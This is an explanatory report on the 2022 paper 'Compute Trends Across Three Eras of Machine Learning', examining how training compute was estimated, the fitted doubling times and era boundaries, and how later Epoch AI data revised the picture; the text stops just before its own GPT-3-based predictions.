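# Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning: the 2022 paper and forecasting by growth regime

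## What did the paper measure, and how good were its data?

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) measures how much computation researchers have used to train machine learning systems since 1952. Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu, Marius Hobbhahn and Pablo Villalobos collected 123 systems, estimated how much arithmetic was used to train each one, and fitted growth rates to the results. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. For a separate group of very large models, it doubled about every 10 months from late 2015. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, now maintains the dataset. According to *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the dataset's fields, it contains 3,731 models, 1,429 of them with an estimate of training compute.

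Training compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s, which looks almost the same, is the number of operations a chip performs each second.

Progress in machine learning depends mainly on better algorithms, more data and more compute. In OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez argued that algorithms and data are difficult to track, while compute is "unusually quantifiable". Sevilla and colleagues adopted this reasoning and used compute, counted in operations, as a measurable proxy for progress. To link compute to what systems can do, they relied on scaling research such as Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

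Training compute is better evidence about the direction of a whole field than about the merit of one model. Amodei and Hernandez listed several influential results that needed little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They estimated that it took about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly one forty-thousandth of what OpenAI used three years later to train its language model GPT-3. A newer model doesn't always take more compute, either. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 did not follow that pattern, as Epoch AI explained in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

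### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in equal periods of time, so its logarithm plotted against the date forms a straight line. Fitting that line is called a log-linear fit, and the line's slope is the growth rate. "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" gives this rate in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

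Take a slope of 0.6 OOMs a year. In one year the quantity grows by a factor of 10^0.6, or 3.98, so about fourfold. Fourfold growth is two doublings, which makes one doubling every six months. The general rule follows from asking how long a line of a given slope takes to climb by log₁₀ 2, which is 0.301:

doubling time in months = 12 × 0.301 / slope ≈ 3.61 / slope

Calculating doubling times from the published slopes gives slightly wrong answers, because the authors round the slopes to one decimal place. For the years before 2010, they give a slope of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which converts to a doubling time of 18 months. The doubling time they print is 21.3 months, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.17, so it is better to use the printed doubling times.

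### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers often don't report training compute in their papers. In those cases, the authors estimated it by one of two methods, which they took from Amodei and Hernandez and described at length in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*.

The first method counts operations. A neural network consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a dense transformer, every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word). During the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, each parameter costs one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass then works out how to adjust the network. It needs two calculations per layer, one for the parameters and one for the layer's inputs, and each costs about as much as the forward pass. That adds four operations to the first two:

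training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Six times 175 billion times 300 billion is 3.15 × 10²³, so training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, did the same calculation with a more exact parameter count and got 3.14 × 10²³. They left out the attention operation, which a transformer uses to relate tokens to one another, because it typically accounts for less than 10% of the total.

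The factor of six has exceptions. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count. Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and then learns from how good they were, needs its own formula. For one common version, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives ten operations per parameter for each token the model writes: two to write it, two to check it against a reference copy of the model, and six to learn from it. Without the reference copy, the total is eight. Few systems in the 2022 dataset needed a formula like this, but recent language models do.

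The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is always below 100%, since chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) report in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that GPT-3 was trained on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips for 14.8 days. Each chip ran at 24.6 trillion operations a second against a peak of 125 trillion, a utilisation of about 20%. Multiplying the number of chips by the time and speed again gives 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. This agreement is weak evidence for the total, because OpenAI supplied both the total and the speed, and the training time may simply be one divided by the other. Patterson and colleagues do not list the training time among the measured quantities.

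The hardware method is weakest in its estimate of utilisation, which most papers do not report. The authors' guide recommends assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. For GPT-3, assuming 30% would have given 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 50% more than the true figure. But in their summary of the paper, Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), the authors write that they often assumed 10%, which would have given about half the true figure. They also write that they often had to guess the type of chip from the year of publication. For these reasons they preferred to count operations whenever they could.

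For well-documented systems the two methods agree closely:

| System | Counting operations (FLOP) | Hardware (FLOP) | Larger ÷ smaller | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image recognition) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 | OpenAI |
| VGG (image recognition) | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 | OpenAI |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech recognition) | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 | OpenAI |
| Neural Architecture Search (automated network design) | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 1.5 | OpenAI |
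| Llama 2-70B (language) | 8.4 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²³ | 1.1 | Epoch AI |

The authors ran a similar comparison on a few models and found no gap larger than a factor of 1.7. But the comparison is possible only where developers disclosed both the design and the hardware, so it does not measure the error in estimates that relied on a guess about the chip.

### Which systems, and which runs

The authors called a system a milestone model only if it had an explicit learning component, came with experimental results and advanced the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one notability test: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance on the state of the art, or deployment in a notable setting. The authors searched literature reviews, histories of the field, earlier datasets, the most-cited conference papers and Papers With Code, a website that tracked benchmark results.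 They also took suggestions from individuals.

Citations take years to build up, so the rules work poorly for new systems, and the authors say they chose models from 2020 onward by their own judgement. Those choices matter because the newest points are at the end of the trend line, where they have the most influence on its slope. Epoch AI has since tightened the rules, though they still allow staff discretion. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model can now qualify by having over 5,000 citations or by having cost more than a million dollars to train. Epoch AI's *AI models*, the database's front page, still gives the old threshold of 1,000 citations.

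*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* counted only the final training run. Developers usually train a system several times to settle choices such as the number of layers, but they seldom report how much compute those trials used. The omission is large. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. Their estimates for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, are 12.3% and 22.6% over slightly later periods. These are shares of spending. Final runs tend to use chips more efficiently than experiments do, so their share of operations may well be higher.

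If the final run's share of total compute stays constant, the doubling time is the same, because counting the total moves the whole line up on the logarithmic scale without changing its slope. If the share has been falling, the compute behind each new system has grown faster than the 2022 figures imply. Companies rarely disclose the split, and three data points from one short period aren't enough to show whether the share has been constant or falling.

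### The fits and their error ranges

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" used a bootstrap to put ranges around its growth rates. A bootstrap draws a random sample of the same size from the data, allowing the same system to appear more than once, and refits the line. The paper did this 1,000 times and reported the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. It also multiplied each estimate of compute by a random factor between ½ and 2 to allow for errors in the estimates. The factor of 2 comes from the comparison of the two methods.

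That allowance now looks narrow. Epoch AI's current documentation, *Estimation*, gives even its best category of estimate a 90% range of a factor of 3 either way, with a factor of 10 for the middle category and 31 for the most speculative. Amodei and Hernandez had aimed for a factor of 2 to 3. When their OpenAI colleagues extended the series to systems from before 2012, they aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

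A second weakness is that the random factors are independent of one another, so they largely cancel across dozens of systems, whereas a shared error would not. Suppose the estimates were half the true value in 2010 and became steadily more accurate until they were right in 2022. That would add 0.3 OOMs over twelve years, or 0.025 a year, and a true doubling time of 5.9 months would come out as 5.7. Even quite bad estimates can therefore have little effect on the long trends, but they distort short ones more. The same drift over six years would make a true doubling time of between 11 and 12 months come out as 10.

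Before fitting, the authors removed any system whose log compute was more than two standard deviations below the average for systems from around the same date. The removed systems often came from new domains such as poker, the card game Hanabi and hide-and-seek. The authors did not filter out high values, because they wanted to study the models that used the most compute. They admit that they set the threshold to match outliers they had first picked out by eye. The papers they cite from those three domains date from 2017 to 2019, near the middle of the post-2010 sample, where a point has little effect on the slope of the fitted line. The filter therefore probably raised the line and narrowed the error ranges more than it changed the doubling time.

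The paper reports some of its figures inconsistently. The authors count 123 systems in the introduction but plot 121 in the main graphs. They report removing five, which leaves 118, yet the graph that highlights the low outliers marks seven. The window for comparing a system with its contemporaries is 1.5 years in the text and 2 years in the table of definitions. These discrepancies probably don't change the doubling times by much, but nobody could reproduce the fits exactly from the paper alone. However, the authors published the dataset, including the reasoning behind each estimate.

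### Which way the biases push

The authors concede that their sample leans towards systems that appear in academic publications, are described in English, and seem notable to them, which tends to mean large and recent systems.

The academic bias leaves out commercial systems whose developers published little. If these include some of the largest recent systems, the trend line ends too low and the measured doubling time is too long. The authors give undisclosed large models as one possible reason for the slower growth they found in the largest systems. They expect the English-language bias to matter little and don't say which way it would skew the results. The dataset includes Chinese and Korean systems such as PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA, but if it misses large recent models from elsewhere, the measured doubling time is again too long.

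The authors argue that any surplus of large, recent models from selecting by notability lengthens the doubling time, because compute for the largest models grew more slowly than for the rest. Their fits for 2016 to 2022 support this, with a doubling time of 6.7 months when the largest models are included and 5.9 months when they are not. The authors do not discuss an opposite effect. If hand-picking from 2020 onward favoured models that were famous for their size, the last points are too high, which makes the line too steep and the doubling time too short. From 2010 to 2022 the doubling time is 5.6 months with or without the largest models, so the two effects may roughly offset each other over that period.

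The small sample is another concern, especially for the early decades, where 19 systems cover 58 years. The authors expect that a larger search would find more obscure, low-budget papers from recent years than from earlier ones. They think this would slightly lengthen the doubling time before 2010 and shorten the recent one. By June 2026, Epoch AI's database held 3,306 models from after 2010 and only 215 from before, which fits the expected skew toward recent years.

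## What are the three eras, and how were their boundaries chosen?

Sevilla and colleagues divided the history of training compute into three eras, with boundaries around 2010 and in late 2015. Around 2010, growth sped up as researchers took up deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. In late 2015, a few systems began to use far more compute than anything else of their time, starting with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that plays the board game Go. Sevilla and colleagues call these systems large-scale models and all others regular-scale, and they fit a separate line to the large-scale models. The second era's trend continued alongside this new one after late 2015.

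| Era | Systems fitted | Number of systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% range (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre Deep Learning, 1952 to 2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Deep Learning, 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-Scale, September 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The middle row seems to combine several fits. The authors' summary gives it an end value of 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but a line that starts at 7 × 10¹⁴ in 2010 and doubles every 5.7 months reaches about 3 × 10²² by 2022. Their more detailed results, from 77 systems, give an end value of 2 × 10²² and a doubling-time range of 5.1 to 6.2 months. The summary's doubling time and count of 72 systems match a fit that starts in 2012, while its range and end value resemble those of a fit that stops in 2016. The doubling time is nearly the same in all of these fits, so the mix-up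 mainly makes the result look less precise than it is.

Before 2010, training compute grew about as fast as Moore's law, under which the density of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Afterwards it grew much faster than chips improved. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), compute rose by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, while the performance per dollar of graphics processors (GPUs) rose by only 0.12. Larger budgets account for most of the difference, as spending on a typical training run roughly tripled each year.

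### 2010 or 2012?

Histories of the field often start the deep learning era with AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in September 2012. AlexNet was large, its developers trained it on GPUs, and it beat older methods by a wide margin. Sevilla and colleagues argue that earlier systems already had some or all of these features. Researchers had explained how to use GPUs for large machine learning models by 2005 and were training image-recognition networks on them by 2006. In 2009 Raina and colleagues described a network with 100 million parameters. In 2010 Cireşan and colleagues built networks with up to nine hidden layers, compared with eight in AlexNet, and greatly improved on the best results for recognising handwritten digits.

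Speech recognition changed early too. Deng, Yu and Hinton organised a 2009 workshop around the argument that the field needed deep networks to overcome its remaining problems. This had become the dominant view by early 2012, before AlexNet's win, and four leading speech laboratories set it out in a joint paper that year.

All of this evidence is about methods, so the authors did not pick 2010 to make the bend in the compute line look sharper. But the evidence doesn't establish when compute began to grow faster. To test that, the authors tried only one other boundary, 2012, and the results hardly changed. The doubling time before the boundary falls from 21.3 months to 19.6, and the one after it rises from 5.6 to 5.7. A large effect was unlikely because only seven systems move from one era to the other. The authors did not try dates further away, such as 2006 or 2014, or a gradual bend instead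 of a sharp one.

The ends of the fitted lines give some further support to 2010. With a boundary there, the early line ends at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the regular-scale line starts at 4 × 10¹⁴, so the two almost meet. With a boundary in 2012, the early line ends at 3 × 10¹⁵ and the later one starts about thirteen times higher, though part of that gap may be growth in the months between the last system on one line and the first on the other. "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" reports no jump in compute at the start of the deep learning era, and a 2010 boundary fits that finding better.

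OpenAI had put the boundary at 2012. In a 2019 addendum to *AI and Compute*, Girish Sastry and three colleagues extended the data back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years up to 2012. Using the same boundary, Sevilla and colleagues found a range of 15.6 to 25.0 months, which is consistent with that result. Sastry and colleagues also noticed that the "AI winters", periods when investment in the field collapsed, had little effect on the compute researchers used.

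### Picking out the large-scale models

The 2015 boundary depends much more on judgement. Sevilla and colleagues first looked at the graph and marked the systems that seemed to stand apart. Then they looked for a rule that would select the same ones. The rule compares each system with others published within two years of it:

Z = (log compute of the system − average log compute of its contemporaries) / standard deviation of its contemporaries

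A system counts as large-scale if Z is at least 0.76. If the standard deviation is 1.5 OOMs, for example, the system has to be 1.14 OOMs above the average, which means about fourteen times as much compute.

The authors say openly that they justified the choice after the fact. They name thirteen systems that could reasonably go on either side, among them OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. They also repeated the fits for 2016 to 2022 with lower thresholds:

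| Threshold | Large-scale models | Their doubling time (months) | 95% range (months) | Regular-scale doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 | 7.6 to 21.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 | 7.8 to 19.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 | 8.3 to 22.1 | 6.7 |

The slower growth of the largest models evidently doesn't depend on the exact threshold. But this test can't show that two populations exist, because if you cut a single population into an upper and a lower part, moving the cut slightly will usually barely change either trend.

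The counts show no sign of a natural division either. If log compute followed a single bell curve, about 22% of systems would score above 0.76, and 20 of the 83 systems in the paper's data (24%) did. Two well-separated populations would leave few systems near the threshold, but twelve score between 0.54 and 0.76. That is about twice as many as a single bell curve would put there, though with numbers this small the surplus may be chance.

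The starting date has a similar problem, because the paper looked for large-scale models only from late 2015 onwards. Some systems in every period use much more compute than average, so applying the same rule to 2012 would have identified "large-scale" models then too.

The step up in late 2015 looks real. Better evidence for it comes from the paper's separate analysis of record-setting models, those that used more compute than every earlier system. Selecting these models requires no threshold, and their fitted line ends at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP before the boundary and resumes at about 10²¹ FLOP after it, a jump of more than 300 times.

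The slower growth after the step is less certain. Among record-setters, compute doubled at almost the same rate before and after 2016, every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016 and every 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022. The later figure leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two successors of AlphaGo that used exceptional amounts of compute. With them included, the doubling time is 8.5 months in the paper's table and about a year in its text. Each fit uses only seven to nine systems, and outliers can dominate a trend in records, according to the paper. Epoch AI's later *Training compute of frontier AI models* also excludes the two programs from its preferred fit, because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data.

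The large-scale trend also covers different fields over time. Its early systems include game-playing programs, while GPT-3 and other language models come later. Sevilla and colleagues fitted each field separately and found doubling times of 4.8 months for language and 6.0 months for vision. They found no consistent trend for games, where the range for the growth rate extended down to zero. The slope of the large-scale trend may therefore partly reflect differences between Go programs and language models.

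### One trend or two?

By 2022, published growth rates for the deep learning years seemed to contradict one another. Amodei and Hernandez had found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, based on 15 systems, and thought the trend might well continue for several more years. In *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov reported that the trend had stopped at about the time they published. The compute of the largest training run had doubled around ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Keeping up with the earlier trend would have required a training run about 100 times as large as GPT-3's. Sevilla and colleagues summarise Lyzhov's finding as a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020.

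One explanation is that a single trend slowed after 2017, so Amodei and Hernandez measured the fast part and Lyzhov the slow part. The other is that large-scale models split off from the main trend, and the earlier analyses mixed the two groups. To compare these explanations, Sevilla and colleagues divided their data at December 2017, when DeepMind presented its game-playing program AlphaZero. The table gives doubling times in months, with 95% ranges in brackets.

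| Systems | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8) |
| Large-scale, from September 2015 | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5) | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6) | 10.7 (7.8 to 27.2) |

The doubling time in the first cell is close to the 3.4 months that Amodei and Hernandez found, but it is based on twice as many systems. Their small sample was therefore not the main reason for their high growth rate, although they had deliberately chosen systems that used a lot of compute for their time.

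Compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude in five years. Growth at the regular-scale rate would account for about 3.2 of those. The remaining 2.3 are roughly the gap between the regular-scale and large-scale trends. On the two-trend reading, growth looks this steep partly because the comparison starts with a regular-scale model and ends with a large-scale one.

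Lyzhov's result has a similar explanation. According to Sevilla and colleagues, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Their trend line for large-scale models gives about 2 × 10²² FLOP for October 2017. AlphaGo Zero used about nine times that amount, while GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times the trend value for 2020. A comparison that starts with a system so far above the trend will show almost no growth, even if compute for the group as a whole is growing steadily.

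In the table, growth over the whole period is slower than in either half, both for all systems and for regular-scale systems. This is possible because the trend lines for the two halves don't meet. For all systems, the first ends at 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower, so a single line through both has to be flatter. Removing the large-scale models shrinks the drop to about fivefold, which slightly favours treating them as a separate trend. These gaps also make doubling times measured over four or five years poor evidence of a slowdown from 3.7 months to 4.5, especially as their ranges overlap almost completely.

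*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* favors two trends over one because its authors think that two trends better predict what happened after 2017, when the single trend failed, and that a sharp break in funding explains the large-scale models.

The argument from prediction is weak. "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" drew the large-scale line in 2022 using the same systems that line is supposed to predict, and two lines will nearly always fit better than one. Separating the groups also moves the slowdown into the large-scale group rather than removing it. The doubling time there rises from 3.0 months before AlphaZero to 8.7 months after it. The ranges for those two periods are the only ones in the table's first two columns that don't overlap.

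The authors support the funding argument with outside cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar (DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II) and $4.6 million for GPT-3. Companies might have accepted these sums, which were large for the time, for the publicity or, with GPT-3, for the prospect of sales. But the authors call the estimates rough and say that without inside knowledge they can't tell a new category of project from a continuation of the old trend. Amodei and Hernandez had offered a more technical explanation for the same years. They wrote that adding more GPUs to a training run brought diminishing returns until 2016, when new methods and specialised chips began to raise the limit on how much hardware a run could usefully employ. If that is right, the jump could have happened without companies suddenly becoming willing to pay more.

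There is therefore good evidence that the compute used in the largest training runs jumped around 2016, but little evidence that these runs form a separate population with its own growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues seem to have had similar doubts. In their summary of the paper, they list the three eras among its "more speculative contributions" and acknowledge that the slower large-scale growth might be noise.

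### Why might the largest models have grown more slowly?

Sevilla and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the slowdown, if it is real. One is the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their list price. The shortage could explain only the later years of the pause that Lyzhov described, which began in 2018.

Engineering difficulties would have lasted longer. The largest models don't fit in the memory of one chip, so engineers have to split them into groups of layers and train these in parallel on many chips. Doing this efficiently often takes a dedicated team. Budgets may also have been a limit. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million to $12 million, and that a run large enough to stay on the old trend would have cost $200 million to $1.5 billion. Few companies would have spent that on one model in 2021. The last cause the paper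 suggests is that developers did not disclose some large models.

Epoch AI's cost report suggests a simpler explanation, that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero flatten the trend line because they came early and were large even compared with later models. The report also concludes that spending on the largest runs grew more slowly, by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year compared with 0.5 for all systems. But it derives those costs from the same compute estimates, so they aren't independent evidence of the slowdown.

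### The two lines cannot both continue

The large-scale trend is higher than the regular-scale trend but grows more slowly, so the two lines will meet if both trends continue. The paper doesn't calculate when, but its published fits are enough to do so. Regular-scale compute doubles every 5.7 months, or 0.63 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, and large-scale compute doubles every 9.9 months, or 0.36 OOMs a year, so the gap closes by about 0.27 OOMs a year. In early 2022 the large-scale line stood at 8 × 10²³ FLOP and the regular-scale line at 2 × 10²², a gap of 1.6 OOMs. At that rate, the lines would meet in about six years, around 2028. Within the 95% ranges for the two slopes, the date could be as early as 2025 or as late as 2036.

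Running the same arithmetic backwards gives a gap of about 3.3 OOMs in September 2015. On the paper's fits, the gap measured in OOMs therefore halved within the period studied. This may be why the paper describes it inconsistently, as 10 to 100-fold in the abstract and as two to three OOMs in the conclusion.

After the crossing, a typical regular-scale model would use more compute than a typical large-scale one, which contradicts the definition of the groups. At least one of the growth rates therefore had to change. Epoch AI recognises the problem in its cost report, where straight-line projections for the start of 2030 put the cost of training at $500 million for an average milestone model and $80 million for a large-scale one.

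## Did the three eras hold up as more data came in?

The first test on newer data again found slow growth among the largest models. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used the database that grew out of the 2022 paper, keeping only models with at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. On a logarithmic scale, a line that bends once, becoming flatter after about 2017, fitted these models far better than a straight line.

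Lohn attributed the slowdown to diminishing returns. OpenAI's results on a set of programming problems implied that increasing the training budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the success rate from about 65% to 75%, and that a billion dollars would raise it only to about 80%. The time between GPT models was also growing, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. Lohn thought companies were becoming more reluctant to increase their spending, and doubted that anyone could return to the growth of the 2010s.

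Lohn was right that the pace of the 2010s would not last. OpenAI measured a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018. At that rate, the largest training run would have grown from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 to about 6 × 10²⁷ by July 2025. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run at that time, for xAI's language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. That is still 24 times as much as GPT-4 used 28 months earlier, or about fourfold growth a year, so growth had not slowed further.

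Companies also remained willing to spend on compute. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the three months to September 2026, up from $433 million for all of 2023.

### Straight line or bend?

Lohn allowed that compute across all models might be growing more smoothly than compute for the largest models, but thought testing this would require a more representative dataset. In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the 2022 analysis with 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, up from 98. Compute for these models grew 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% range of 3.7x to 4.6x. That is a doubling time of 5.9 months, so the second era's growth rate had held. Compute for models released after the 2022 paper grew 4.4x a year, but the range of 1.5x to 11.8x makes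 this weak evidence on its own.

For frontier models, now defined as the ten largest by training compute at the time of release, growth averaged 5.3x a year over the same period. To find out whether either rate had changed along the way, Epoch AI compared four curves:

- a simple exponential, which is one straight line on a logarithmic scale
- a kinked exponential, made of two lines that meet at a breakpoint
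- a discontinuous exponential, made of two lines that need not meet
- a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate itself keeps rising

A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well, so a fair comparison has to charge for flexibility. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities the fit can adjust, n is the number of data points, and L is the probability that the fitted curve assigns to the data. A lower score is better. With 100 data points, each extra adjustable quantity adds 4.6 to the score, so it is worth including only if the better fit lowers the score by more than that. Scores are comparable only if they are for the same set of models, which means within a single column of the table.

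| Curve | Notable models | Frontier models | Frontier models without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1351.9 | 239.3 | 222.4 |
| Kinked | 1358.1 | 201.4 | 201.5 |
| Discontinuous | 1361.3 | 195.1 | 203.2 |
| Hyperbolic | 1354.5 | 276.1 | 261.6 |

Lohn uses a convention in which a difference below 2 means nothing and one between 5 and 10 is strong evidence. Lohn's difference in favour of a bend was 32.

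The simple curve scores best for notable models, so no breakpoint is needed to describe the data after 2010. But this result isn't robust. When Epoch AI refitted the curves to resampled data, the kinked curve beat the simple one in 42% of samples and the discontinuous curve beat it in 46%, so growth may have sped up at some point. The comparison also doesn't test the 2010 boundary, because it includes no earlier models.

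At the frontier, the kinked curve clearly fits better than the simple one. Its advantage in the last column is 20.9 points, which corresponds to odds of about 35,000 to one if both curves were equally plausible beforehand. Those odds overstate the evidence, because BIC treats the data points as independent, and whether a model makes the top ten depends on the models before it. On the kinked curve, growth slows to 4.2x a year after a bend in about 2018. The 2022 paper dated the start of its third era to September 2015, before Epoch AI's range for the bend, which starts in October 2016. It also gave large-scale models a much lower growth rate of 2.3x a year.

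Whether the growth rate fell permanently is less clear. The discontinuous curve scores only 1.7 points worse than the kinked one, and it puts recent growth at 4.8x a year, not far below the 5.3x for the whole period. The data therefore can't distinguish a lasting slowdown from a single break in the level of compute. Epoch AI also tested each curve on models left out of the fit. The average squared error was 0.53 for the simple curve, 0.51 for the kinked one and 0.54 for the discontinuous one, so adding the bend hardly improved the predictions.

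Epoch AI offers a tentative explanation for the bend. Before 2018, experiments were small compared with the hardware available, and researchers could scale up quickly on modest clusters of GPUs. Beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build.

With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, Epoch AI reports slower recent growth of 3.3x a year, based on a kinked curve, which forces the two trend lines to meet. The discontinuous curve scores 6.3 points better and gives recent growth of 4.4x a year, so the lower figure depends on that constraint.

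It also depends on compute estimates that Epoch AI has since abandoned. An earlier Epoch AI count of very large models listed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first above 10²³ FLOP, with over ten times the compute of anything before them. Its current table gives 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Master and 6.5 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Zero, at least 150 times less, so neither program set a record. The reason may be that Epoch AI no longer counts the simulated games.

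The same table undermines the best evidence for a third era, the more than 300-fold jump in compute that Sevilla and colleagues found in record-setting models around the start of 2016. Records in the table rise about 160-fold between September 2014 and January 2016, but in several steps, and two language models account for the first of these steps, before any version of AlphaGo appears. Since 2013, no record-setting model has used more than about eight times the compute of the previous one, so the apparent jump now looks like a period of fast but continuous growth.

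### From "large-scale" to "top ten at release"

The 2022 rule for large-scale models compared each model's compute with the average for its contemporaries. Adding obscure, low-compute models to the database lowers that average, so medium-sized models can become "large-scale" even though their own compute hasn't changed. With Lohn's filter, one extreme record raises the 10% threshold for every later model. A ranking avoids both problems, because adding small models doesn't change the top ten and an outlier takes up only one place.

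Epoch AI applied the old definition to its 2024 data and found growth of 3.7x a year since 2010, compared with 5.3x for the top ten models. Part of the apparent recovery in frontier growth since the 2022 paper therefore comes from the change in which models count. Any group size from the top five to the top twenty gives growth between 5.2x and 5.4x a year. But as developers release more models each year, a group of fixed size becomes a smaller and more extreme share of the total, which probably makes measured frontier growth somewhat faster than growth in a typical model's compute.

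Epoch AI still uses the term "large-scale", but now applies it to any model whose training took more than 10²³ FLOP, a fixed threshold unrelated to the 2022 groups.

### Language models reach the frontier

Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, and May 2024, much faster than in the field as a whole. Among the ten largest language models at each date, Epoch AI found that the growth rate changed in about mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3. After that, compute grew 5.0x a year, with a range of 3.1x to 7.3x.

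In the current Epoch AI table, GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in June 2018, when the largest training run so far had used 8.7 × 10²¹. Less than two years later, GPT-3 set a new record with 3.1 × 10²³, about 17,000 times as much as GPT-1. OpenAI could increase compute that fast because other developers had already shown that far larger runs were possible. Once language models held the record, further growth required larger clusters than anyone had used, and compute grew more slowly, by about 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

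A slowdown in one group's growth can therefore mean that the group has caught up with the frontier, while the field keeps growing at the same pace. Extending the 9.5x annual growth rate from GPT-3 would have predicted 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the largest run in July 2025, about 60 times what Grok 4 used. The 2022 paper's regular-scale trend was catching up with its large-scale trend, so it could also have slowed once it got there. Instead, language models took over the frontier, which has since grown at about the rate the paper found for regular-scale models.

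### A test from GPT-3

Epoch AI checked its growth rates by starting from GPT-3 and predicting the training compute of later record-setting models. At 4x to 5x growth a year, GPT-4 would have used 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Google's Gemini Ultra 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models fall within these ranges, but it had derived the growth rates from data that included both models. Using only models from before GPT-3, it found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, which would put GPT-4 anywhere from 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

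The doubling times in the 2022 paper allow a stricter test because they appeared a year before GPT-4. The predictions below are this report's own calculation, not Epoch AI's. They start from 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020 and apply the paper's doubling times of 9.9 months for large-scale models and 5.7 months for regular-scale ones.

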